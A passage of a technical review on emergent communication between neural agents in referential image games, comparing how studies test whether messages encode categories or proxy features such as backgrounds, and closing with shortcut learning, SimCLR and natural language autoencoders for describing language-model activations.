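Either measure can be high even when the message doesn't convey a category. A meaningless message gives an abstractness of 1, because the receiver has no reason to prefer *O* to *S*. A message about the details of one picture can give a high efficiency, because pictures of the same category usually resemble each other more than pictures of different categories do. If both values are high, the receiver must be relying on features that the pictures in a category share, and little on those that differ between them.

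The table gives medians over 40 pairs of agents per environment. The last three columns show how often a simple classifier could identify a feature of the object from the message's symbols. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Environment | Efficiency | Abstractness | Shape (%) | Colour (%) | Size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct signal | 0.986 | 0.992 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| indirect signal | 0.992 | 0.853 | 82 | 99 | 99 |
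| no signal | 0.771 | 0.511 | 62 | 68 | 87 |

With a direct signal, the agents communicated almost only about categories, but their messages conveyed little about shape. Missing shape information hardly lowers the efficiency, because only one of the 31 other categories differs from the target's in shape alone. If all categories were equally common in the test, a code that ignored shape could still reach an efficiency of 1 − 0.5/31, or about 0.984. Messages can therefore score high on both measures without conveying every feature that defines a category.

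### Agents that shifted to categories late in training

In the second environment, an abstractness of 0.853 means that the receiver gave 57% of the probability to the picture the sender had seen and 43% to another picture of the same category. Surprisingly, the agents mostly did not communicate about differences between the two pictures' backgrounds, even though the backgrounds might have been clearly different and nothing in the game discouraged the agents from doing so.

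Early in training, the agents quickly became good at picking out the sender's own picture. Abstractness and category communication efficiency lagged behind, rising gradually over 1,000 epochs, or about 128 million games. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the receiver may learn to separate the categories because it only ever compares pictures from different ones, and that this gives the sender a weak incentive to signal them.

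Other researchers may have stopped training too early to see this shift. Lazaridou and colleagues trained their agents on 1.6 million games, about an eightieth as many. But their agents also had to handle 463 concepts instead of 22 categories, and their sender could compare the two pictures directly, so longer training might not have had the same effect. Bernard and colleagues also did not test their agents on noise. Abstractness depends on how the receiver uses a message, so the sender could still have been signalling the background while the receiver ignored it.

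Both measures were much lower in the third environment, which is odd because it is nearly the same as the second. If the 22 training categories are equally common, a random distractor shares the target's category in only about one round in 22. A perfect code for categories would still win about 97.7% of rounds, so agents could gain little by also signalling other details of the picture. The amount of training may explain some of the gap, since agents in the third environment trained for only 200 epochs, although Bernard and colleagues report that longer training made very little difference there in preliminary runs.

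Colour was one of the features that agents in this environment signalled least reliably. Agents had favoured colour in the coloured-shape games by Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues and by Ohmer and colleagues, so the preference evidently doesn't hold for every set of pictures and kind of training.

### An adversary that forges pictures

Most collections of photographs aren't sorted into categories, so designers can't always choose distractors by category. Bernard and colleagues wanted a change that would help in the third environment without needing category labels, so they added a third network, the adversary.

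1. The sender's message goes to both the receiver and the adversary.
2. The adversary generates a picture from the message.
3. The receiver has to pick the target from three candidates: the target, the distractor and the forged picture.
4. Training improves the receiver's ability to recognise the target, and the adversary's ability to produce forgeries that the receiver mistakes for it.

The sender's reward still depends only on whether the receiver can tell the target from the distractor. The idea is that low-level features are easy to forge. If the message gives only the shade of the background, the adversary can produce a picture in that shade, so the receiver needs other information to identify the target and the sender gains by providing it.

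The adversary raised the median abstractness from 0.511 to 0.594, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Efficiency barely changed, going from 0.771 to 0.768. The agents therefore relied less on details of individual pictures without becoming better at communicating about categories. The messages became more informative about size and position but less so about colour. Many of the forgeries reproduced the original picture's background, so the messages still contained information about the background. In the second environment, the adversary made abstractness rise sooner but did not increase it in the long run.

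Even this modest gain may not be entirely due to the adversary. Generated pictures have visible flaws that would make the forgeries easy to spot, so the researchers first passed the target and distractor through an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The receiver therefore no longer saw exactly the same picture as the sender, which could by itself have discouraged the agents from using fine detail. The agents without an adversary saw the original pictures, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

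The researchers had first tried a simpler method, adding random noise to the pictures so that the exact pixel values would no longer match. In preliminary experiments, this made training less reliable and had no visible benefit. One likely reason it didn't help is that noise largely averages out over many pixels, so the overall shade of a background barely changes.

All of these results are limited to synthetic scenes in which the background varies independently of the object, which is rarely true of photographs. The researchers recorded each run's scores at the point in training where its category communication efficiency was highest, and chose the learning rates to maximise the same measure. The medians therefore describe the agents at their best on that measure, not at the end of training. Both choices require category labels, even in the environment that was meant to work without them.

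### Turning the pictures, or adding a second task

In their game with 128 photographs, Mihai and Hare also tried to discourage hashing codes without using labels. The table covers agents whose vision networks learned during the game. The category score again runs from about 1.4 for a code unrelated to the objects to 5 for a perfect match. The last column gives the average rank of all candidates of the target's kind, which would be about 60 for a hashing code and about 7 for a code that fully captured the kind of object.

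| Change to the game | Success (%) | Category score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94 | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| noise added to the sender's picture | 94 | 1.51 | 57.3 |
| sender's picture rotated | 92 | 1.59 | 55.8 |
| noise and rotation | 90 | 1.58 | 55.8 |
| noise and rotation, sender also predicts the rotation | 72 | 2.05 | 42.9 |
| the same, with a pretrained vision network | 84 | 2.19 | 40.2 |
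| both pictures cropped and recoloured separately | 72 | 2.00 | 42.4 |
| the same, sender also predicts the rotation | 53 | 2.22 | 37.2 |

The program rotated pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Rotation alone had little effect on the category score, but the score rose considerably when the sender also had to predict the angle. This second task was chosen because a network usually has to recognise something in a picture to tell which way up it goes. In a photograph of a ship or an aeroplane, however, bright sky at one edge may be enough to reveal the angle.

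When the receiver had to predict the rotation instead, success dropped to 58% and the category score was only 1.85. The receiver never sees the rotated picture, so the message has to convey both the target and the angle in at most five symbols.

The pretrained network in the table had learned without labels, using SimCLR. Pretraining raised both success and the category score when the program added noise and rotated the pictures, but slightly lowered both in the harder game with separate cropping and recolouring. Most of the other changes that raised the category score made the agents less successful. Mihai and Hare attribute this to conflicting demands on the vision network, since the game rewards features that work like hash codes, while predicting rotation requires more structured ones.

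Even the best category scores are closer to 1.4 than to 5. The messages also convey much more than the object's category. If they conveyed only the category, the target would be among the receiver's top five in 36% of rounds, but in these games it was there in at least 92%. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that the extra information could describe meaningful attributes, such as a car's colour, or could be a hashing code that survives the alterations.

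Mihai and Hare's earlier version of the study, which introduced the rotation task, used a single trained model for each setting. Noise appeared to raise success from 89% to 94%, and a vision network with fixed random weights beat one trained in the game by six points. Both differences disappeared when the researchers averaged over seven runs, although the rotation task again raised the category score. Several of the studies of noise also drew conclusions from single runs, so those conclusions may not hold up either.

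### Describing a set of pictures

A single picture has countless details that could identify it, but far fewer of them are common to ten different red triangles and absent from ten other shapes. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, built their games on this idea. They compared three:

- In the reference game, both agents see the same pictures, and all the targets are copies of one picture.
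- In the set-reference game, both agents still see the same pictures, but the targets are different examples of one concept.
- In the concept game, the targets are again different examples, and the receiver's examples differ from the sender's.

The sender's vision network turns each picture into a vector. The sender averages the target vectors and the distractor vectors separately, then produces its message from the two averages. The receiver then decides whether each picture is a target, so guessing is right half the time.

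The games used either generated shapes, with ten targets and ten distractors per game, or photographs of birds, with five of each. For shapes, the reference game covered combinations such as "red triangle". The other two games also included broader concepts, such as "blue" or "red or blue", which a single object can't define. For birds, the concepts in those two games were species.

To see whether messages matched concepts, Mu and Goodman calculated adjusted mutual information:

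AMI = (*I*(*M*,*C*) − E[*I*]) / (max(*H*(*M*), *H*(*C*)) − E[*I*])

where *M* is the message, *C* the concept, *I* their mutual information, *H* the entropy, and E[*I*] the mutual information one would expect by chance. A score of about 0 means that messages and concepts match no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. Subtracting E[*I*] avoids the problem with the normalised score of Dessì and colleagues, where arbitrary symbols could reach about 0.5.

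| Pictures | Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts (%) | Accuracy, new concepts (%) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shapes | reference | 97 | 98 | 0.04 |
| shapes | set reference | 92 | 87 | 0.59 |
| shapes | concept | 88 | 75 | 0.66 |
| birds | reference | 93 | 89 | 0.05 |
| birds | set reference | 89 | 78 | 0.17 |
| birds | concept | 88 | 73 | 0.26 |

The most accurate agents again had the messages least related to concepts. Part of the difference in AMI could come from the games using different concepts, so it is fairer to compare the agents on the same game. When all the agents played the reference game with shapes, those trained on it had an AMI of 0.04, compared with 0.43 for those trained on set reference and 0.60 for those trained on the concept game.

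In the set-reference game, both agents see identical pixels, which had led to low-level codes in other experiments. Yet when agents trained on this game were moved to the concept game without further training, their accuracy was 90% with shapes and 75% with birds, compared with 50% and 56% for agents from the reference game. A varied set of targets can therefore push agents towards shared properties even if sender and receiver look at the same pictures.

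As the number of targets grew, the agents increasingly used similar messages for similar concepts, in both games and for both kinds of picture. With only one target, giving the agents different pictures helped for birds but not for shapes.

The results for birds are weaker, with an AMI of 0.26 at best. Birds of the same species also share plumage and often a habitat, so the average of five photographs may still contain useful cues other than the species.

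### Names that work only for familiar categories

In both of Mu and Goodman's new games, agents were less accurate on new concepts than on familiar ones. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports a much worse failure in a game where the sender saw a photograph and the receiver had to choose the matching category from five candidates. The agents trained on 80 kinds of object and then played with 20 others.

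On the new categories, the agents were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Comparing the pictures' vectors from DINOv2, the vision network the agents used, gave the right answer 50.2% of the time. So the agents had useful information about the new categories, but their code left out most of it. The study concludes that they had memorised a separate label for each training category.

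Such a label does carry category-level information about the categories the agents learned it for, but it differs from a description like "small, red, round", which could apply to an object they had never seen. Rewarding categories can thus produce names that don't extend to anything new. When the same study rewarded agents for communicating about continuous properties of the same pictures, they reached 75.9% with two properties, where guessing would give 50%. Bernard and colleagues' tests were easier in this respect, because their ten new categories were new combinations of familiar features.

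### Does it help if strangers understand the code?

Two agents that always play together can settle on any private code. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether larger groups develop codes that outsiders can understand. The agents drew sketches of 20 straight strokes instead of sending symbols, and the receiver chose among ten candidates. Every agent played with every other agent in its group, and Kim then paired senders with receivers from separately trained groups.

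To keep the comparison fair, training stopped when agents succeeded within their own group 95% of the time on handwritten digits, or 60% of the time on small photographs of objects. The table shows how often they succeeded with agents they had not trained with.

| Pictures | Agents trained alone (%) | Largest groups (%) | Size of largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 22.9 | 89.8 | 256 |
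| objects | 15.7 | 46.0 | 64 |

An agent trained alone plays both sender and receiver, and strangers understood little of its sketches. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. For digits, strangers understood sketches from the largest groups almost as well as group members did. Having many partners on only one side, such as many senders and one receiver, helped much less.

Kim also compared the sketches with reference drawings optimised only to resemble the target picture. Sketches from larger groups were closer to these drawings, and agents whose sketches were closer had more success with strangers (the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74). The sketches still looked highly abstract to a human eye.

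The experiments above don't show that larger groups make agents signal categories. The sender and receiver always saw different pictures of the same digit or kind of object, so even an agent trained alone was rewarded for conveying the category. Its sketches worked when it read them itself but failed with agents it hadn't trained with, so a code can convey categories without being widely understood. Similarly, two pairs of agents that use symbols can both name every object perfectly and still assign the symbols differently.

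An additional experiment with photographs of faces points the other way. Both agents saw the same picture and were not rewarded for conveying a category, yet larger groups again had more success with strangers. Agents could succeed with strangers by sketching the light and dark areas of each photograph. Such success shows that a code relies on something separately trained agents can all find in the pictures, and a low-level feature can be as easy to find as an object.

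### What each change requires and what it leaves available

For each change, the table shows what help designers have to provide and which proxy features agents can still use. The last column is partly inferred from how each game works, because most of the studies did not test for these proxies individually.

| Change to the game | What designers provide | Proxy features still available |
|---|---|---|
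| different pictures of one category | category labels | anything typical of the category, such as its usual background |
| distractors from other categories | category labels | any detail of the target picture |
| sets of targets | category labels | properties common to the whole set |
| separate cropping and recolouring | a choice of alterations | whatever survives them, such as layout and surroundings |
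| predicting rotation | a second task | cues to which way is up, and robust hashing codes |
| adversary | a network that generates pictures | details that are hard to forge |
| larger groups that sketch | many agents and a way of drawing | any visible pattern that strokes can copy |

The methods with the clearest results, Bernard and colleagues' direct-signal environment and Mu and Goodman's games, need someone to label in advance which pictures belong together. The agents find ways to signal these categories but don't discover which categories are worth having. With labels, designers could also teach the agents names directly, as Lazaridou and colleagues did in their labelling task.

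Altering the pictures doesn't require labels, but the designer still has to decide which features matter. Recolouring assumes that colour is irrelevant to an object's category, which is reasonable for cars but less so for birds whose species differ mainly in plumage. The adversary relies least on such decisions, and its effect was also among the smallest.

Features that nearly always accompany a category pose a problem for all of these methods. If ships always appear on water, then water is in both agents' pictures of a ship, is absent from most distractors, appears in every set of ships and remains visible after moderate cropping. Agents would earn almost the same reward by signalling water as by signalling ships. To stop them from using water as a proxy, designers need pictures that separate the two, such as ships in dry dock and water without ships. Bernard and colleagues could separate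 object and background because they generated their own scenes, but designers who use photographs first have to know which features tend to occur together.

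## How can one tell which input features a message carries?

A feature of a picture can be present in the sender's internal vector without affecting its symbol, and it can affect the symbol without affecting the receiver's choice. The available tests apply to different stages of this process, so a result at one stage may be weak evidence about the next.

### What success on noise shows

Agents that win with random noise can communicate without objects, but their symbols may still carry information about objects when they play with photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents that succeeded on noise after training on the different-image game also won 83% of games with different photographs. Their symbols must therefore have conveyed something that pictures of one concept tend to share, even if it was only a typical background.

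The reasoning behind the test also has a gap. Bouchacourt and Baroni assumed that agents would succeed on noise if they ignored objects and fail if they relied on them. But a network always gives an answer unless its designers let it abstain. Suppose a sender recognises each concept by a weighted sum of VGG's numbers and sends the symbol with the largest sum. One sum will still be the largest when the input is a noise vector, and a receiver with similar weights could find the vector that matches the symbol. If 100 symbols each covered an equal share of the noise vectors, the pair would win 99.5% of games with two candidates, even if every symbol correctly named a concept in photographs.

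This extreme case fits the 2018 agents badly, because training on the same-image game made the sender's representations of two pictures of one concept less alike. Still, the noise test alone can't rule out naming.

Where the noise enters also matters. In the 2018 experiment, it apparently replaced VGG's output, and an entry in that output might respond to fur or wheels. Agents that compared two such entries would succeed on noise vectors, but with photographs they would be comparing amounts of fur. The result therefore doesn't establish that the agents relied on pixels. Dessì and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because their pixel noise passed through the agents' vision networks.

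### What failure on noise shows

Dessì and colleagues call the noise test "not sufficient" to conclude that agents have learned meaningful symbols, and a short calculation supports them. Their noise pictures had 224 × 224 pixels, with every value drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50,176 such values has a standard deviation of 1/√50,176, or about 0.004, so all the noise pictures had practically the same overall brightness and colour. They also had the same texture, since random pixels look equally grainy in every picture. Agents that signalled only brightness, colour or texture, all standard examples of low-level features, would therefore almost certainly fail the test.

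Counting how many different symbols the sender uses for noise would help show whether the vision network had made all noise look alike. If the sender uses only one, the agents' failure on noise is not evidence about how they tell photographs apart.

Dessì and colleagues also trained agents with the older "informed" sender, and the results show how hard the scores are to interpret. Cropping, recolouring and blurring each agent's images separately lowered success on photographs from 31.2% to 27.7% but raised success on noise from chance to 3.6%. In the main experiment, the same alterations had removed success on noise.

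### Swapping the target and replacing the distractor

When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and distractor, the sender's symbol changed in more than 99% of noise pairs. They took this as a sign that the sender was comparing the two images.

Much of this result follows from the agents' success. If the symbol stays the same after a swap, the receiver gets the same symbol and the same two candidates, so on average it can win only one of the two rounds. If this happens in a share *u* of pairs, and the sender always sends its most probable symbol, then

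success rate ≤ 1 − *u*/2

Whatever code they use, agents that win 95% of games with noise must therefore change their symbol in at least 90% of pairs, and agents that win 87% must do so in at least 74%.

A sender that ignored the distractor could come close to the observed figure. If it spread noise vectors evenly over 100 symbols, two random vectors would get different symbols 99% of the time. That is the highest average it could reach, because an uneven spread makes matching symbols more likely. A figure above 99% is therefore slight evidence that the sender compares the target with the distractor. The strength of this evidence depends on the exact value, and Bouchacourt and Baroni report only that it exceeded 99%. Chance could explain 99.1%, but 99.9% would be hard to reconcile with a code for the target alone.

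Replacing only the distractor would separate the two kinds of code more clearly. If the sender sends A when the target has the higher score and B when it has the lower one, the message for a target that scores 0.7 changes from A to B when a distractor that scores 0.9 replaces one that scores −0.4. A name or a hash of the target would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the distractor.

Even if a message only compares the target's score with the distractor's, replacing the distractor will not always change the symbol. The symbol changes only if the target's score lies between those of the old and new distractors. Each of three random scores is equally likely to be the middle one, so this happens in a third of cases. A researcher who expected the symbol to change almost every time would wrongly conclude that the message is not a comparison.

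Bouchacourt and Baroni did not vary the distractor alone. The design of their sender makes it plausible that their agents compared pictures, but agents can succeed on noise without doing so. The main sender of Dessì and colleagues never saw the distractors, and without augmentation its receiver still picked out noise pictures far more often than chance.

### What similarity scores miss

The RSA score covers all pairs of pictures, so the pairs that matter most for categories, those showing the same concept, barely affect it. In the 2018 study, the test photographs formed about 10.6 million pairs, of which only 20,745, or 0.2%, showed the same concept. If an agent ranked all pairs by similarity exactly as VGG did, except that it moved every same-concept pair from the top of the ranking to the bottom, its RSA score would only drop from 1 to about 0.99. Yet it would treat two photographs of beavers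 as less alike than any photograph of a beaver and any photograph of a bayonet.

This is why it was important that the study measured same-concept similarity separately. A low score can also mislead, because one easy feature can dominate a representation that still contains information about categories.

### What scores based on labels miss

Purity and mutual information compare the sender's symbols with labels, and both tend to rise when the sender uses more symbols. Dessì and colleagues also trained agents with other vocabulary sizes, which shows how large this effect is. The table compares two codes from agents with separate vision networks. The last column gives the expected score if the program assigned equally frequent symbols at random.

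| Training | Symbols used | nMI | WordNet similarity | nMI of random symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augmentation | 512 | 0.48 | 0.12 | about 0.36 |
| no augmentation | 2,044 | 0.50 | 0.08 | about 0.51 |

The second code looks slightly better on normalised mutual information alone, but a comparison with random symbols shows that the first is clearly more closely related to the categories.

Correcting for the number of symbols doesn't help with a feature that the labels leave out. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues could discover their agents' code for position because they generated the scenes and knew where each object was. A score based only on shape and colour could have made the same code look meaningless. The 13 messages they could not match to any attribute may likewise have encoded something they had not recorded.

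A feature outside the labels can also produce a high score if it tends to accompany one of them, as water accompanies ships.

### Trained probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a network's internal vector or from a message. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut and colleagues trained linear probes on messages of 64 numbers. The messages described pictures from 52 categories that had not appeared in the game's training, such as olive trees and carpenters. Depending on the sender, the probe predicted the right category for 77 to 90% of pictures. A probe trained on one sender's messages had an average accuracy of 83 to 90% on messages from other senders in the same population.

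The messages evidently contained information that distinguished the categories, and the senders encoded it in much the same way. But a probe learns to use any information that helps it, and green foliage would help a lot in telling an olive tree from a carpenter. The agents may also ignore the information that the probe finds. Similarly, in one game with coloured shapes, the sender's vision network encoded the object's position, but the messages left it out.

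These agents' pretrained vision networks are a further complication. To see how much communication training added, Mahaut and colleagues sorted each network's output into as many clusters as there were categories and used the cluster as the message. With these messages, agents with the same vision network won 49.8% of games with ImageNet pictures, compared with over 98% after communication training. The training clearly helped the agents tell pictures apart, but this comparison doesn't show whether it added any information about categories.

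If a probe fails to recover a feature, the message may still carry it in a form the probe can't extract. A linear probe, for instance, will miss a feature that shows up only in a nonlinear combination of the message's numbers.

### CSAR

Two recent tools search for the meaning of parts of messages instead of giving the whole code a single score. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents CSAR, short for "count, select, ablate, repeat". Its input is a list of messages, each with a set of labels for what the message was about. The algorithm works as follows.

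1. List the sequences of neighbouring symbols and the combinations of labels that occur.
2. For every sequence and label combination, count how often they occur together and compute their mutual information.
3. Record the pair with the highest value as a unit of the language.
4. Delete that pair wherever both parts occur together, then repeat until no symbols or labels remain or a set limit is reached.

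The mutual information is

*I*(*F*;*M*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

where *x* records whether the message contains the sequence, *y* records whether the labels include the meaning, and the sum runs over the four possible cases. If a symbol occurs in half of all messages, and always and only when the target is red, the value is 1 bit. If the symbol has no connection with red, the value is 0.

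Boldt and Mortensen first tested their CSAR algorithm on artificial languages whose dictionaries they knew. On a scale where 1 means recovering the dictionary exactly, CSAR scored 0.79, and two older methods for aligning words between languages scored 0.38. This kind of check isn't possible for languages that agents have invented, because nobody has a correct dictionary for them.

They then applied CSAR to Mu and Goodman's games with generated shapes. The targets in these games range from copies of one picture (reference) to varied examples that differ between sender and receiver (concept). The labels covered five shapes, six colours and the words "and", "or" and "not". In the table, synonymy is the entropy of the symbol sequences that go with one meaning, and polysemy is the entropy of the meanings that go with one sequence.

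| Game | Pairs found | Labels per pair | Synonymy | Polysemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 1,124 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| set reference | 396 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| concept | 351 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The reference game produced by far the longest list, but it is hard to read as a dictionary because its first six entries pair symbol 29 with "ellipse", "gray", "green", "rectangle", "triangle" and "white". This fits Mu and Goodman's finding that the messages in this game had almost no relation to the concepts. CSAR produces entries even then because it continues until it runs out of symbols or labels, so a long list doesn't show that the code is meaningful.

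In the concept game, the first entries in the list are more specific. The sequence "3 6" goes with "not gray" and "7 7" with "not blue". Symbol 32 goes with "circle", but further down it also goes with "ellipse", "rectangle", "triangle" and "square". It might signal that the concept involves a shape, or it might stand for something the labels don't cover.

Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that CSAR assumes someone has already divided the meanings into labels. Their test on human-written photograph captions shows what can happen when a label is missing. The labels named only objects, and CSAR paired the word "kitchen" with the label "oven", "snow" with "skis", "street" with "car" and "bathroom" with "sink". An English reader can see that these words describe the surroundings, but if agents had invented the words, a researcher could easily have concluded that the agents were naming ovens and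 skis.

### ASRD

Vanderplaetse and colleagues designed Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) to look for fixed positions in a message. It groups messages by the value of one attribute, such as all messages about pictures with a filled first shape, and finds the positions that contain the same symbol throughout the group. It then discards positions whose symbol is the same in every group, since these can't distinguish one value from another.

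In one of Vanderplaetse and colleagues' experiments with drawings of two shapes, seven of a message's ten positions never changed. In the other three, the sequence "10-10-10" meant that both shapes were filled and that one was a square and the other a circle. They could name this pattern only because they had added "both filled" to the list of attributes. The spatial relation was also on the list, so the lack of a rule for it is evidence that the messages did not carry it, although the sender could still have signalled it in a way that varied from message to message.

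ASRD finds a rule only if a symbol is constant across a whole group, so a symbol that accompanied red squares 95% of the time would produce no rule. For the drawings, Vanderplaetse and colleagues first removed any message that made up less than 15% of the messages for a given combination of shapes and position. This makes rules easier to find, but it also removes exceptions that might show a rule to be wrong.

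On photographs, ASRD found 12 to 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked a combination of eight symbols to a single value of one attribute, such as "skateboarding". People on skateboards also tend to share a pose, so one can't tell from the rule whether the sender was responding to the pose, the board or something else. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that ASRD depends heavily on how well the data are structured, and that attributes are harder to define for complex pictures.

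Like purity, both tools can therefore show which labels go with a sequence of symbols, but they can't reveal a feature that nobody has labelled. They are more useful for checking suspected proxies. If a researcher adds labels for background, brightness and position, the tools can compare these with the object labels, provided that the same features don't always appear with the same objects.

### Looking at the pictures behind a message

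Researchers can also search for features without labels and interpret them afterwards. Mahaut and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to break messages down into features, such as the one for black dogs on white backgrounds. Because people easily see patterns in small groups of pictures, the researchers tested their interpretations blind. One of them sorted 30 sets of ten pictures without knowing whether each set belonged to a feature associated with messages about faces, a feature associated with messages about places, or neither, and did well above chance.

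This is good evidence that the groups were real. But the three categories were very broad, and the check didn't test what a feature responds to within a group, such as the dogs or the colour contrast.

### Changing one property of a picture

The most direct way to find out is to edit the picture. Suppose the sender sees a dog on a lawn. An editor can replace the lawn with a carpet, recolour the dog, or put a cat in its place, leaving everything else as it was. Let *x* be the original picture, *x*′ the edited one, *m*(*x*) and *m*(*x*′) the sender's messages about them, and *C* a fixed set of candidates that includes *x*. Two quantities are of interest:

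- the share of pictures for which *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′), which measures the effect on the message
- *p*(*x* | *m*(*x*), *C*) − *p*(*x* | *m*(*x*′), *C*), where *p* is the probability that the receiver gives to *x*, which measures the effect on the choice

Testing whether the receiver uses the feature is necessary because a sender may signal something that the receiver ignores. If the sender also sees the distractors, they have to stay the same when the picture is edited. Any edit will change some symbols, because some pictures lie close to the boundary between two symbols, so the comparison also needs edits of similar size to features that should not matter.

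Another version makes the receiver choose between two features. The sender sees a ship on water, and the receiver's candidates are a ship in dry dock and water without a ship. Neither candidate is the original picture, so a code tied to exact pixels doesn't help. If the receiver mostly picks the water, the message works as a signal for water, even if its symbols closely match the label "ship". Bernard and colleagues' measure of abstractness similarly keeps the message and changes the candidates.

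Existing experiments only partly answer this question. Mahaut and colleagues turned pictures grey, shifted their colours, resized them or blurred them after training, but they applied the same change to both agents' pictures. A code for brightness could still work without colour, because sender and receiver would still see the same brightness. Altering only the sender's picture would be a stricter test of whether the message depends on the altered property.

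Dessì and colleagues altered the two agents' pictures separately after training and found that agents trained without augmentation needed the two pictures to be nearly identical. The test doesn't show which property mattered, because it combined cropping, recolouring and blurring.

Agents can adapt to changes made during training, so these changes can't show which features the agents would have used otherwise. The switch from position to colour in the games with coloured shapes shows what agents use when position doesn't help, but not how much the codes of agents trained without the change depended on position.

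Editing a photograph can change more than the intended property. Cutting out a dog leaves edges that never occurred in training, and a new background may alter the overall brightness. Generated scenes avoid much of this because a program can change one property and redraw the whole scene. With photographs, using several different edits of the same property is safer than relying on one.

### The tests compared

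| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result means | What a negative result means | Main way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise test | let trained agents play with noise | success: the code works without objects | failure: the code doesn't work on this noise | a naming code can succeed and a brightness code can fail |
| different pictures | show the receiver other pictures of the same categories | success: messages convey something typical of a category | failure: the code needs details of one picture | typical colours or backgrounds are enough |
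| target swap | exchange target and distractor | symbol changes: it depends on which picture is the target | symbol stays: the receiver can't be right in both orders | naming, hashing and comparing all change the symbol |
| new distractor | keep the target and replace the distractor | symbol changes: the sender uses the distractor | symbol never changes: it probably depends on the target alone | a two-symbol comparison changes only a third of the time |
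| RSA score | compare two networks' similarity rankings | high: they arrange the pictures alike | low: they arrange them differently | same-concept pairs hardly affect the score |
| purity, mutual information | compare symbols with labels | above chance: symbols are related to the labels | at chance: no relation to these labels was found | extra symbols raise the score, and proxies can match labels |
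| probe | train a classifier on vectors or messages | accurate: the information is available | inaccurate: this classifier can't extract it | the receiver may not use the information |
| CSAR, ASRD | search for symbols that accompany labels | strong pair: symbol and label go together | no pair: no link of the kind searched for | an unlabelled feature appears under a related label |
| looking at pictures | inspect pictures that share a symbol or feature | clear group: a feature worth testing | no clear group: people can't name what is shared | the most striking shared property may not be the one that matters |
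| editing one property | change the sender's picture and keep the rest | message and choice change: the property matters | no change: it has little effect in these pictures | an edit can alter other properties too |

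## Do other learned systems hide proxy features behind good scores?

In a referential game, a good score doesn't show which features the agents use, because agents can succeed using many different features. Other learned systems can have the same problem, but each has constraints that rule out some unintended solutions. An image classifier has to reproduce human labels. In contrastive learning, a network has to match altered versions of the same picture. A natural language autoencoder, a recent tool for inspecting language models, writes its messages in English.

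### Image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term "shortcut learning" in their 2020 article *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with this layout, but misclassified the shapes when they switched corners because it was relying on their position.

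Labels prevent a classifier from inventing its own names, but they don't specify which feature of the picture it should use. In the training pictures, position and shape predicted the label equally well. A network can rely on the wrong feature even when another predicts the label better, as Hermann and Lampinen found with networks that favored an easy feature over a more reliable one.

Labels do, however, rule out hashing codes. A classifier has to match human labels on new pictures, and relying on a feature unrelated to the category would do no better than chance. Its proxies therefore have to appear with the category, as water does with ships. To reveal them, researchers need test pictures that separate the proxy from the object, like those with the stars in the wrong corners.

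### Contrastive learning

SimCLR, a contrastive learning method, trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. Dessì and colleagues point out that this is very close to picking a target out of a set of distractors. In SimCLR, however, both sides share one network, each acts as sender and receiver at once, and the "messages" are continuous vectors instead of symbols.

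Without alterations, the task would be trivial, because even an untrained network turns identical pictures into identical vectors and so could match them. Cropping makes the task harder, but the network can still match crops by their colours. One crop of a photograph of a ship may show the mast and another the hull, yet both will contain much the same mix of blue and grey.

Chen, Kornblith, Norouzi and Hinton, who introduced SimCLR in 2020, showed that colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity, were enough to tell crops of different pictures apart. They suspected that networks would use this shortcut, so they combined cropping with random colour changes. A simple classifier could then identify objects much more accurately from the network's features than after training with cropping alone.

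Experiments also show the similarity to the referential game. Dessì and colleagues took a SimCLR network that had never played the game and treated the position of the largest number in one of its output vectors as a symbol. With 128 candidates, the network won 56.9% of rounds on new photographs and 47.4% on new categories, and it performed at chance on noise. The vision networks of agents trained with augmentation nearly matched SimCLR on ImageNet and three other classification tests.

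The lesson of the games therefore applies most directly to contrastive learning. Changing the colours removes one shortcut, but others can remain. The agents trained with the same alterations as SimCLR still used symbols for birds on branches and dogs indoors, so these alterations do not prevent a network from relying on an object's surroundings.

### How natural language autoencoders work

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that the AI company Anthropic uses to describe activations in English.

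1. The researchers record an activation *h* at one layer and position while the model processes a text.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description.
3. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns to predict *h* from the description, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

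The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average.

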